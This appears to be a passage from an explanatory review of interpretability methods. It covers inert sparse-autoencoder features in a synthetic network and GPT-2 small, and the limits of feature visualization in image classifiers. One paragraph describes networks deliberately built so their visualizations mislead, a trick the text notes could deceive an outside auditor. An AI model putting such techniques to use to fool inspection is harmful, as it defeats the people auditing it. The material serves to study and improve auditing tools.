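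The models in this study were small by current standards: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and an older kind of network, the LSTM. Because the design needs only a model's inputs and outputs, researchers could use the same pairs to test an explanation of a much larger model, by working out what the explanation's labeled units imply about the edited review. This would test whether the output depends on the concept, but not whether a particular unit carries that concept. It also requires texts in which people can change one thing without changing the rest, which is easier with restaurant reviews than with, say, mathematical proofs.

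### SAE features that match a concept but never fire

In a small synthetic network, researchers can know which concepts the model represents as well as which are in its input. Bal trained a network to compress 32 concepts into eight dimensions, with each concept absent 95 percent of the time. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 128 features on the network's activations. A good SAE allowed four features to be active at once, and a deliberately poor one allowed 13.

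Bal paired each of the 22 concepts with the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the concept's. By a common standard, an SAE has recovered a concept if the cosine similarity between the two directions is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each concept alone, 500 times, and checked whether the paired feature ever became active. If it didn't, Bal called the feature causally inert, because ablating a feature that is already at zero has no effect.

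| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original run: inert, out of 22 pairs | 2 | 17 |
| Repeat run: pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 | 18 |
| Repeat run: inert, out of those | 2 | 3 |

The figure of 17 makes the problem look worse than it is. Bal writes in the abstract that all 17 features passed the 0.90 standard, but the poor SAE recovered only about 11 percent of the concepts in the original runs, so most of the 17 were bad matches that the standard would have rejected. The repeat run, which Bal set up to give exactly the same results every time, is a better guide. In that run, 9 percent of the recovered features in the good SAE and 17 percent in the poor one were inert, including some with a similarity above 0.999.

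These near-perfect matches occur because the network stores concepts 1 and 8 in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$, and the good SAE has one feature along that line. The feature's activation is roughly $\max(0,\, h \cdot d)$, where $h$ is the network's activation vector. It is 1 when concept 1 is present ($h = d$) and 0 when concept 8 is present ($h \cdot d = -1$). Bal's matching ignored sign, so the feature counted as an almost perfect match for both concepts.

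Bal distinguishes two ways a feature can be inert. This one is read-inert for concept 8, in that watching it will never reveal the concept and ablating it has no effect. But it isn't write-inert, because setting its activation to $-1$ adds $-d$, the direction of concept 8, to the reconstruction. In the experiment, a push of this kind moved the output for concept 8 about 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. The feature never takes a negative value by itself, so this is another case where steering produces an effect the feature doesn't have in ordinary use.

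A matching rule that accounted for sign would have rejected every inert match in the repeat run, so the problem is avoidable, at least in this network.

A second problem with the poor SAE was that a feature could point in the right direction yet repeatedly be left out, because these SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. One feature was so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between two computers changed whether it counted as inert. Absorption also leaves a feature inactive when its concept is present, but it requires one concept to be a special case of another, which was not the case here.

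Bal tried the same test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts from geography to beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions in GPT-2, so Bal estimated each one from eight prompts about the concept and eight others, and lowered the similarity required for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those seven features was inert. With so few cases, the true share of matching features that are inert could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

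The low number of matches may be more informative. One feature was the closest to eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This may mean that the SAE doesn't separate these concepts, or only that the estimated directions were poor. Unlike in the synthetic network, the right answer isn't known in a real model. But anyone can still do the easiest part of the test, which is to check, before putting a feature in an explanation, whether it is active when its concept is present.

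### Pictures made to activate a unit

Some image networks also contain units whose correct labels are known, because each unit in the last layer of a classifier stands for one class. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) used such units to test feature visualization, a popular way to find out what a unit responds to. The method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active, which produces a picture that might suggest "feathers" or "cats".

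If the picture for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in a network called Inception-V1. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, the picture for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizzas were.

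Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have unusual colors and textures and still show a cat. But the pictures also failed in the middle layers, which include units that researchers have described as detecting parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations are misleading by design. In one, they added a detector that tells photographs from synthetic images. It passes on the signal of a feather unit for photographs and the signal of a donut unit for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in real photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When they did this throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A company that controls the network could use this trick to mislead an outside auditor.

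The pictures can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network, because a visualization shows where a unit's activation is highest and reveals little about its activation elsewhere. Between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.9$ the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of even whether its activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

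The proof concerns only guarantees, so visualizations may still often be informative in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and testing those by other means. The experiments covered only image classifiers, but the mathematical point also applies to labels for units in large language models when the labels are based on the passages that activate each unit most. Those passages are at least real text.
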